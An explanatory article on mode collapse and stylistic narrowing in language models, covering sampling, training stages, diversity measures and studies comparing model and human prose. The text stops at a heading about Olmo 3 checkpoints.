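# Does training on varied writing make language models less formulaic?

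## What do "mode collapse" and "stylistic narrowing" mean, and how are language models trained?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Companies train these models further to serve as assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Assistants write fluently on almost any subject, but they tend to give similar answers to the same request and to reuse the same phrases, sentence patterns and story elements. Researchers call the general problem mode collapse. One proposed remedy is to train the models on more varied writing. Most of the relevant research dates from 2025 and 2026.

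Short stories show the problem. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story 20,000 times, using five minimal prompts such as "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, a character named Elias in 26.5%, and at least one of eleven words in 88.3%. More than half of the stories from Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, compared with 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The four models were mostly small, cheap ones, but Hamilton and Mimno saw the same repetition in larger models from the same families.

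### Sampling and temperature

At each step the model takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of a word. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This drawing is called sampling. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

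p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Because the probabilities multiply, modest differences in confidence have large effects on variety. If a model gives its most likely token a 99% probability at each of twenty steps, it produces the same twenty-token passage in about 82% of answers, compared with fewer than one in a thousand at 70% per step.

Users can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature (T). The network gives each token a score, and the program makes the token's probability proportional to exp(score / T). At T = 1, the model's distribution is unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1, raising T to 2 changes them to 75% and 25%, and lowering it to 0.5 changes them to about 99% and 1%. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

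An early test suggests that sameness isn't just a result of low temperature. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes asking text-davinci-002, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, "are bugs real?" The model kept replying that there is no one answer. Little changed at temperature 1.4. At 1.9, the text still followed the same template at first, but soon broke down into nonsense. A higher temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, whether or not it makes sense.

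### The stages of training

Most makers of commercial assistants publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI released all of its data for a family of models called Olmo 3, so these models are a good example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage of training.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in an enormous text collection. The training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to give the actual next token a higher probability. It minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, which is lowest on average when the model's predictions match the frequencies in the text. If writers continue an opening in fifty ways, the best prediction spreads probability over all fifty. The result is a base model, which continues documents of any kind and may well continue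 a question with more questions.

Olmo 3 trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. Web pages supplied 76% of them and academic PDFs 14%, with code and mathematics making up most of the rest. The team removed spam and duplicates, scored the web pages with a quality classifier whose examples of good text included two sets of chatbot conversations, and repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times. The team then added a stage it calls midtraining, with another 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and question answering. More than half of that text was synthetic, meaning largely generated by models. So a recent base model has already trained on a fair amount of assistant-like prose, and it does not simply reflect how people write.

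All training after the base model is called post-training. It is the shorter stage, taking about nine days for the largest Olmo 3 model, compared with 47 for the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token objective but trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. The model learns the style of these responses as well as their content. Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.15 million prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for general chat. Other models generated much of the response text, and the team replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

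Preference optimisation uses comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices as a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its responses score higher. Taken alone, this objective has a degenerate solution, which is to give the single highest-scoring response every time. Developers have therefore usually added a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the output distribution of a reference model, typically the model as SFT left it:

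maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the score, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference model's.

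The preferences need not come from people. For many of Olmo 3 Instruct's roughly 260,000 preference prompts, the chosen response came from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a tiny Qwen3 model, on the theory that the model being trained learns from the contrast. Larger models write longer answers, and Ettinger and colleagues found that training on such pairs makes a model wordy, so they limited the length difference in the chat pairs to 100 tokens. A model could pick up a habit of using certain phrases in the same way, and that would be much harder to spot than length, which is easy to measure.

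The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the judge with a program. The model writes a group of answers to, say, a mathematics problem, and the program checks each against the known solution. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A program can't check open-ended writing such as a eulogy this way, so the Olmo 3 team used a language model as the judge for open-ended chat. They also dropped the KL penalty, as is now common.

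### Mode collapse, and why it is not model collapse

In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution. The phrase "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older way of making images. A GAN pairs a generator, which turns random numbers into images, with a discriminator, which is trained to tell those images from real ones. In the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Ian Goodfellow described mode collapse as a generator turning many different random inputs into the same output. He wrote that complete collapse was rare but partial collapse was common, such as a batch of images that all show the same dog from different angles. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains the danger with a proof that the best generator against a fixed discriminator maps every input to whichever image the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Training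 a language model against a fixed reward model with no KL penalty creates much the same incentive.

Conjecture extended the term to language models in a November 2022 post. Besides the question about bugs, the post describes requests for a random number between 0 and 100. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. The post originally attributed this to RLHF, but was later corrected because OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, and reports more collapse in this model than in RLHF models. This mistake is a good reason to define mode collapse without including a theory of its cause.

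Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few of the many acceptable responses to a prompt. Giving the same answer to a sum every time doesn't count, because a sum has only one right answer. Concentration can occur in individual word choices or in whole responses. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the diversity of next-token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. For example, a model might give equal probability to "old" and "weathered" as the next word, but write about a lighthouse keeper in either case.

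Mode collapse can appear in one model after one round of post-training, whereas model collapse develops over successive generations of models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define model collapse as a degenerative process in which one model's output pollutes the next model's training data. Rare patterns disappear first, and later the distribution bears little resemblance to the original. To demonstrate this, they fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. The damage was minor when they kept 10% of the original text in each round. Researchers dispute how much model collapse threatens real systems. *Position* (2025), which reviews 28 earlier publications, lists eight definitions of the term and objects that many prominent studies assume developers discard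 all earlier data at every step.

### Sameness of what, and between what?

People who complain that AI writing is "all the same" may mean several things. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes repetition within a single model from homogeneity across models. As an example of the second, it reports that two models in the Qwen series returned the same sentence, word for word, when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) found a similar overlap in a test of divergent thinking in which models list words. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common answers in all three model families tested. If different models converge like this, switching between them will not give a user much variety.

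The best-known example from Jiang and colleagues also shows how easy it is to overstate the point. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and described two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%, behind the sculptor and the pickpocket. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that the answers are concentrated, but they also found a long tail of rarer images. These came from only some of the models, and many appeared in answers that listed several metaphors. A collapsed distribution can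 keep its alternatives at low probability, and a prompt or further training could then make them more common again.

Both of these comparisons hold the prompt fixed. A model's responses can also be similar across different prompts, and this is probably the sameness that ordinary readers notice, since few people ask the same question repeatedly. Text-davinci-002 used its "no one answer" template for "are AIs real?" as well as for the question about bugs. A model could pass a test of variety on every prompt and still end a recipe, a condolence letter and a product review with the same rhythm.

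That last kind of repetition is about style. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, offer a useful way to write the distinction down. They split the distribution of texts into two factors:

P(y) = ∫ R(z) Q(y | z) dz

R(z) is the distribution over what a text is about, such as its topic, intent or plot. Q(y | z) is the distribution over ways of putting that content into words. Overused subjects, such as lighthouses, are a problem in R. Springer and colleagues want to preserve the broad R of pretraining and let post-training change Q freely, because they expect the gains in helpfulness to come from changes to Q. This approach addresses repetitive content but not formulaic wording.

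Stylistic narrowing is the loss of variety in Q's phrasing, syntax, tone, structure and rhetorical figures. A rhetorical figure is a recognised pattern of expression, such as a list of three, or a statement that the writer denies and then replaces ("this is no mere recipe, it is a way of life"). Good human writers use both. They become a problem when a model uses them at the same rate in every register. A register is a variety of language tied to a situation, such as a news report, a sermon, a forum post or a contract. Style and content sometimes overlap, and a stock metaphor arguably belongs to both.

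### The proposal

The proposal is to train a model on text from many registers, authors and rhetorical traditions so that it writes in more varied ways. This seems reasonable because next-token training rewards matching the frequencies in the data. Much depends on the stage of training at which the varied text is added.

One place to add varied writing is the pretraining corpus. This is the most expensive option, and Springer and colleagues point out that web-scale text already spans a great range of registers and styles. It is unclear whether any extra variety would survive post-training.

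Fine-tuning on a single writer's work is far cheaper, and it might well remove the stock phrases of assistants. But the model's outputs could remain just as similar to one another, now in that writer's style, so a test of this method has to check for both stock phrases and similarity among outputs.

Fine-tuning on a mixture of writers and registers directly tries to increase variety, but its effect depends on how prompts are paired with responses. If similar prompts come with responses in many styles, the training objective pushes the model to reproduce that range of styles. If each style comes with its own cue ("write this as a sermon"), the model can learn to change style on request while its default prose stays the same. Later preference optimisation may narrow the range again.

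Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's post-training data for the source of the lighthouse stories. They found 78,958 stories, including a great deal of fan fiction based on Japanese media, video games and cartoons, and fewer than 4% contained any of the eleven words. Lighthouse stories still dominated the model's output, so in this case varied training stories did not lead the model to write varied ones. Names and settings are content, however, and style may behave differently.

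## How formulaic is model writing, and how is sameness measured?

Stock phrases and similarity among outputs are separate problems. Researchers find stock phrases and other regular departures from human writing by counting the same features in human and model texts. They measure similarity by comparing many model outputs with one another.

### Counting choices

Collision probability is the chance that two outputs, drawn independently, are the same. If a model gives its possible answers the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

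C = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Suppose a model gives three answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, while people's answers are spread evenly over five. The model's collision probability, the chance that two of its answers match, is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44. For people it is 5 × 0.04 = 0.20. The collision ratio is therefore 0.44 / 0.20 = 2.2, and a ratio above 1 means the model gives too little variety. The reciprocal of the collision probability is the effective number of choices, which is how many equally common answers would produce the same chance of a match. It is about 2.3 for the model and 5 for people.

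Squaring the probabilities gives rare answers almost no weight. Fifty answers with a probability of 0.1% each would make up 5% of a model's output but add only 0.00005 to C, so a model could lose them all without any visible change in the score. The measure also doesn't depend on which answers a model gives, so five equally likely bad answers would give a perfect ratio of 1. The ratio also requires human answers to the same prompt, which are hard to get. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. They also point out that different people can give the same answer, for example when completing "as busy as a ___".

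Two stories almost never match word for word, so for longer texts someone has to decide which outputs count as the same. Semantic entropy groups them by meaning. In the usual procedure, a language model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, and answers that do go into one group. The researcher then adds up the probability p(g) in each group g and computes

H = −Σ p(g) log p(g)

Raising e to the power H again gives an effective number of choices, but this version gives rare answers more weight. In the example, it is 2.6 for the model and 5 for people. Mutual implication makes sense for factual answers but hardly for poems, so researchers studying creative writing may instead ask a model to label each text's main idea. Either way, the measure ignores style by design. Twenty paraphrases of one idea count as one choice however different their prose is, and the count doesn't fall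 when twenty different ideas are written in the same sentence pattern.

Measured variety can depend heavily on which comparisons are counted. In the time metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, the effective number of images is 6.23 when every comparison in every answer is counted, but 1.86 when only the 617 answers built on a single metaphor are counted.

### Comparing words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The distinct n-gram ratio is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number. "The cat saw the cat" contains four 2-grams, of which three are different, so its ratio is 0.75.

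Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, computed this ratio for eight million words of model text and eight million words of human text. For 4-grams, it was 0.69 for the models and 0.89 for people. The human texts also contained more than two and a half times as many different words. The phrase "one of the most", among the most common 4-grams, occurred 2,787 times in the model text and 870 times in the human text. Massaro also compared a memoir that ChatGPT generated in 2022 with an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*. The ratio was 0.76 for the ChatGPT memoir and 0.99 for the excerpt, in which Adams almost never repeats a run of four words.

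The ratio falls as a text gets longer because common phrases recur, so only samples of equal size are comparable. It also falls when texts share a topic. If the prompts behind Massaro's model corpus covered fewer topics than the human texts did, this would account for part of the gap. When many texts are pooled, the ratio doesn't distinguish a phrase repeated a thousand times in one document from a phrase used once in each of a thousand documents. Changing one word in a stock phrase makes a new n-gram, so the ratio can miss formulas with interchangeable parts.

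A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean poor writing, either. Samuel Beckett's deliberately repetitive *Lessness* has a 4-gram ratio of 0.42, lower than that of any model text, even though it is by far the shortest text compared.

### Comparing meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. To score a model, they sample perhaps 50 answers to one prompt and average the similarity of all 1,225 pairs. One minus that average is the mean pairwise distance.

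The average similarity between pairs of answers is the most common measure of sameness, but it is easy to misread. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. A score of 0.7 may therefore mean little more than that both texts answer the same question. The average also doesn't show how the answers are distributed, because one dominant idea with a few outliers can score the same as a moderate spread.

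Embeddings are worse still at measuring style. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight annotators to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of model responses, first overall and later for meaning and form separately, with three ratings per pair. Meaning affected the overall ratings most, but form also had an independent effect. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning but only 0.14 with the ratings of form, which was not statistically significant. Matching the responses sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. The best predictor of the form ratings was whether both responses used lists. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but annotators rated its similarity in form 1 out of 5, the lowest score.

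The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs. The similarities among n outputs form an n-by-n matrix with ones on the diagonal. If λ are the eigenvalues of that matrix divided by n, the score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). It equals n if the outputs have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. The score has the advantage that nobody has to sort the outputs into groups, but it is unreliable if the similarities are measured poorly.

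The table below shows these measures for the worked example. Two different answers are assumed to have a similarity of 0.70, in line with the floor that Schaeffer and colleagues found.

| Measure | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Collision probability | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Effective choices, from collisions | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Semantic entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.95 | 1.61 |
| Effective choices, from entropy | 2.6 | 5.0 |
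| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Vendi score | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The people in this example are as varied as five answers allow, yet their mean similarity is still 0.76. The model's mean of 0.83 looks only slightly worse, although its answers match each other more than twice as often.

### Comparing style

A style embedding comes from a network trained to place texts in the same style close together, even when their topics differ. Researchers can average the distances between style embeddings as they do with ordinary ones. The result doesn't show which features two texts share, and it depends on what counted as style in the training examples. The embeddings can also reflect topic, since an author's style and subjects tend to go together. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) benchmarks style embeddings and language-model judges on attributing text to its source. Success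 at that task is weak evidence about variety, because one consistent feature is enough to identify a writer who varies in every other respect.

Multidimensional analysis, which the linguist Douglas Biber introduced in 1988, is easier to interpret. A program counts 67 grammatical and lexical features in each text, such as past-tense verbs, third-person pronouns and passives. Factor analysis then finds sets of features whose frequencies vary together across a large collection. For instance, past tense and third-person pronouns are both common in fiction and rare in contracts, so they help form a dimension that runs from narrative to non-narrative. Biber found six such dimensions, including one from involved, conversational prose to dense informational prose and another from reference that depends on the situation ("over there") to explicit reference. Each text gets a score on every dimension,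 and different registers, such as fiction and contracts, have different typical scores.

The method measures only the features on Biber's list, which doesn't include lists of three or stock closing lines. Averages can also mislead. If a model wrote every text at the midpoint between a sermon and a contract, its average position would match that of a human collection with equal numbers of both.

### How model prose differs from human prose

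The standard comparison is *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart and colleagues, PNAS, 2025). According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, they gave six models 500-word human passages to continue for another 500 words, then counted 66 of Biber's linguistic features. Instruction-tuned models (those with post-training) used present participial clauses, such as "revealing a deeper problem", two to five times as often as people. They used nominalisations, such as "implementation" for "implement", 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people. A classifier that chose a text's author from the six models and a human was right 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing. Boggia (2026) reports in *Artificial Epanorthosis* that the same study found a larger gap for instruction-tuned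 models than for base models, and that the gap did not disappear in bigger models.

Models also make writing less personal. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that essays written with language models have half as many pronouns as essays by people, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when instructed to edit only lightly, models reduced pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%, whereas people revising their own drafts typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

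The size of the difference between model and human text depends on the genre. In scientific prose, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) finds that linguistic features separate the two only modestly, with an AUC of 0.65. Given one text of each kind, the features would pick out the model's about 65% of the time. The model texts contained more negations and adverbial clauses. The gap is probably smaller in this genre because scientific writing is already formal and impersonal.

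### Lists of three and rhetorical questions

Grammatical counts miss most of what readers complain about. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, counted rhetorical figures in 225 argumentative texts. Experts wrote 75 of them, in outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and non-experts wrote another 75; both groups wrote before ChatGPT. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the remaining 75 in answer to questions that Bakhshi derived from the expert pieces.

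| Mean count per document | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of three | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |
| Explicit self-corrections | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Models used lists of three nearly twice as often as experts did, but rhetorical questions less than half as often. The model texts were somewhat longer, and per sentence the models used about 1.7 times as many lists of three as the experts. The models also spread their rhetorical figures more evenly through a text, while experts tended to cluster them. Bakhshi suggests that writers can put a list of three anywhere but need an occasion for a rhetorical question.

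These numbers rely on annotations by a language model, whose reliability Bakhshi did not formally check against human coders. The models' prompts included instructions to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and be honest about uncertainty, which may well discourage rhetorical questions. Bakhshi found no significant differences among the four models on the composite measures, but 12 to 31 texts per model may be too few to detect even fairly large differences.

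The findings show that models overuse some rhetorical figures and neglect others, so "more formulaic" is too simple a description. A fine-tuned model could use fewer lists of three and still differ from human writers as much as before.

### "Not X but Y"

The best-known habit of model prose is to deny one thing and then assert another. Boggia, who uses the classical name epanorthosis, counted how often this figure appears in human texts and in texts from three sizes of Claude. In oratory, the models used it more often than people did (33.5 times per 10,000 words against 14.9), but in informal question-and-answer writing they used it less often (1.3 against 8.2). Boggia found no significant difference in the other five genres, and acknowledges that neither the oratory result nor the question-and-answer result would remain significant after a correction for running seven tests.

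The human baseline is a bigger problem. The argumentative sample is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, where the figure occurs 17.2 times per 10,000 words, compared with 2.4 in the journalism sample. A model that matches Mill's rate does not necessarily match a modern essayist's. The detector may also hide a gap between model and human writing by overcounting the figure in human text. In an Italian test, 82% of the passages it flagged in model text actually contained the figure, compared with only 17% in human text. If the English version has the same weakness, the true human rates are lower than the reported ones.

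Two studies with larger samples found bigger differences. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, counted the Mandarin equivalent in 5,285 answers from five commercial models. The models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a human reference collection, although the human writers had answered different prompts. Peng and colleagues then judged whether each use was needed, based on whether the context had raised X as a possibility and whether rejecting it added information. Of 307 model uses, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, and 1.3% were wrong. Of 33 human uses, a third were unneeded. Claude labeled the model uses, and the team audited the labels.

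The other study concerns "rather than" in research papers on language processing. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in papers from 2019 and 0.99 in papers from 2026, a sevenfold rise. The phrase was even more common in papers that OpenAI models wrote from real titles and abstracts. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of uses as annoying or legitimate without knowing the source. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of the 2026 uses. They seldom agreed on which ones, but each found at least one annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers. A habit that is harmless in any single sentence can spoil a whole document, so testing one short response at a time will underestimate the problem.

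For the newest models, Zamaraeva and colleagues cite an industry study by Druck and colleagues that compared 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 model-written articles on matched topics. GPT-6 Astra used "corrective framing" at about 12 times the human rate. This broad category includes "not just", "rather than" and "does not", so the figure isn't comparable with Boggia's. Bakhshi found that models use self-correction less than humans do, because that count includes writers openly revising their own wording ("or rather"), which models rarely do. Any claim about how much models overuse this device needs to specify the construction, the genre and the human writers in the comparison.

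### Can models match many registers?

A model may write formulaically by default but still be able to use other styles when asked. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested this with Biber's dimensions in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. As they explain in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), they took 500 samples of British English from many genres and gave each model the first 500 words to continue. They then compared the model's continuation with the author's own, which was about 1,500 words long. Base models continued the text without instructions, but instruction-tuned models had to be told to continue in the same style because they otherwise tended to summarise or analyse the passage.

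Style varies even within a human text, so Milička and colleagues scaled each model's average shift by the variation between the two parts of the originals. The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, did best, with a shift comparable to the one between the two human parts. An older base model, davinci-002, also did well, especially on explicit reference, where most others did badly. Most models shifted texts towards informational prose and towards spelling out what a human writer would leave to context.

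Instruction tuning changed fiction the most. Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version that completes text. The chat version's fiction shifted markedly on the dimensions for involved and narrative prose, while its press and academic texts stayed roughly in place. The completion version had also gone through some instruction tuning, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a base model. Giving GPT-3.5 the long system prompt from ChatGPT caused another large shift, making its style closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own under the short prompt.

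Sampling at temperature 0 or 1 made no systematic difference to these dimensions, but language made a large difference. In Czech, the best model's overall shift was about as large as the worst model's in English, and the two purely base models could not produce usable Czech.

These results show that a base model can keep a wide stylistic range when it has 500 words to imitate, but not how varied its unprompted writing would be. The main score is an average, which can hide loss of variety. In the individual scores, the instruction-tuned Llama failed completely on some texts, and those texts clustered at nearly the same values on two dimensions. The models date from early 2025 or before.

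*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) reports that ChatGPT differs from people both in its overall style and in how that style changes between registers, and that prompting reduces some of these differences only marginally. If this holds for newer models, a model asked for a sermon or a forum post will only partly match the way a person would write one.

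### Sameness within and between models

Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the mean embedding similarity between answers was above 0.8. The share was still 61.2% with a more random sampling method, min-p at temperature 2. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

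The evidence for sameness within a model is stronger than the evidence for sameness between models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs of answers with different ideas to the same prompt have a similarity above 0.8, and that the pairs Jiang and colleagues measured exceed that level two to three times as often. Some excess similarity therefore remains after allowing for the shared prompt. In their own tests with 15 newer models, the average similarity within a model was 0.805, which showed no sign of improvement. Scores between models start at 0.71, the same level as answers with different ideas, so the lowest scores are little evidence of sameness.

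Jiang and colleagues also tested for convergence between models by pooling all 1,250 answers to a prompt and picking the 50 most similar. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. The number would be one if the models had nothing in common, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if all the models were interchangeable. The test included no human answers, so we don't know how many different people would turn up in such a group.

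In prompting experiments, the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery. Effective rank, a measure related to the Vendi score, rose by 66% within models. The effective number of ideas, based on a language model's labels, rose from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea became less dominant, but the labeller also failed to classify many more of the answers. The prompt may have changed the wording more than the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier benchmark, NoveltyBench (2025), which used a classifier to judge whether answers were distinct. It found that asking for novelty in the system prompt helped only marginally.

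Qiu and colleagues separated content from form with 25 measures, which they applied to 18 models. They used 279 open-ended prompts, after removing any instructions about style or format, and at least 30 answers per model to each prompt. For every measure they calculated the average distance D within models, between models on the same prompt, and between random pairs of answers to any prompts. They then computed

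N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

N is 1 if answers from different models are as close as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. N was 0.91 for embeddings, 0.34 for BLEU, which measures overlapping words and phrases, 0.12 for opening formulas, and 0.10 for closing formulas. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words.

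This conclusion depends partly on the formula for N. Random pairs answer different prompts, so their embeddings are far apart, which pushes N for embeddings towards 1. The raw distances suggest a different ranking. Embedding distance is 74% greater between models than within them, while BLEU distance is only 12% greater, partly because it is already close to its maximum within a single model. Qiu and colleagues recommend treating N only as a ranking and reading it alongside the raw distances.

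The result for openings and closings doesn't have this weakness. By raw distance, openings from different models differ almost five times as much as openings from the same model, and closings differ three times as much. The use of headers shows a similar pattern. Each model has its own consistent house style, so a user who switches models may get a different-looking answer with much the same content.

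Content can be uniform in one respect and varied in another. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) examines 31 Urdu stories from each of three models, all given the same titles. For more than half of the titles, no two models used the same character name. Yet relationships between the characters were almost uniformly warm, and for two of the models, most stories contained no negative relationships. Counting names worked well for detecting the many Eliases in English lighthouse stories, but it would have missed the uniformity in these relationships.

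Qiu and colleagues also compared models over time, using one release a year from each of five open-weight families from 2024 to 2026. Distances between outputs of the same model changed significantly on 22 measures and shrank on 17 of them, so each model's outputs have generally become more alike. Distances between different models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. The embedding distance between models shrank by 10%, but the distance measured by sentence-by-sentence matching, which agreed better with human judgements of meaning, grew by 9.6%. Differences in closing formulas grew by 169%, while models became more alike in their use of lists. The models were fairly small and their sizes changed from year to year, so the trend may not hold for the largest systems of late 2026.

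## At which stage of training does variety disappear?

Researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training, to find where variety is lost. Companies rarely release the intermediate checkpoints of commercial assistants, so the evidence comes from open models. The most detailed evidence comes from Olmo 3.

### Early comparisons of SFT and RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the comparison that later studies usually start from. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on human-written summaries and then by RLHF with a reward model based on about 64,000 human comparisons. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1.

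The study measured lexical diversity by counting distinct n-grams, corrected for length, and semantic diversity by the average distance between embeddings. It measured logical diversity with a classifier that checked how often sentences from different summaries implied or contradicted each other. The RLHF model's summaries of a given post were much less varied than the SFT model's on the first two measures, with no meaningful difference on the third. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike after RLHF.

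Kirk and colleagues ran two further experiments to investigate the cause. In the first, the SFT model wrote 16 summaries of each post, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest. Across posts, these summaries were about as varied as ordinary SFT output, if not more so, so the reward model's scoring can't fully explain the greater similarity across posts. In the second, they raised the KL penalty, which should keep the model closer to its more varied SFT version. Quality fell, as they expected, but variety fell too.

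The comparison starts from the SFT model, so it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. The result also didn't carry over to general instruction following, where initial tests found no meaningful difference between the SFT and RLHF models. Kirk and colleagues suspect the reason is their measures, which suit short texts. Another possible reason is that the SFT model had little variety left to lose, since all its training responses came from a single OpenAI model.

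### Was the lost variety useful?

A base model's answers can vary because some of them are bad. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) examined what the extra variety consisted of. It compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions, mostly requests for information or advice.

On the controversial questions, the average word overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model. Average length rose from 37 words to 412, and GPT-4's helpfulness rating rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5. On the open-ended questions, GPT-4 judged how much of each base answer the chat model's answer covered. When a base answer contained something the chat answer left out, the base answer was usually unhelpful.

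The base and chat models also answered controversial questions differently. The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answer could change between samples. The chat model more often gave both sides, and did so more consistently. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers several views.

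This is a good explanation of much of the apparent loss in question answering, but length complicates it. A 412-word answer has ample room to cover the content of a 37-word one, and long texts share more common words. The explanation also works less well for fiction. A model can combine five arguments in one answer, but a short story that combined five plots wouldn't give the reader the same choice as five separate stories. Because the coverage test measures information, it wouldn't detect a loss of stylistic variety.

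Lake and colleagues also tried improving the base model without further training, by putting three example questions and answers in its prompt. On the controversial questions, helpfulness rose to 4.0, while word overlap rose only to 0.23. These answers were about half as long as the chat model's, which probably explains some of the difference in overlap. Still, the base model became much more helpful without becoming as repetitive as the chat model.

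### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

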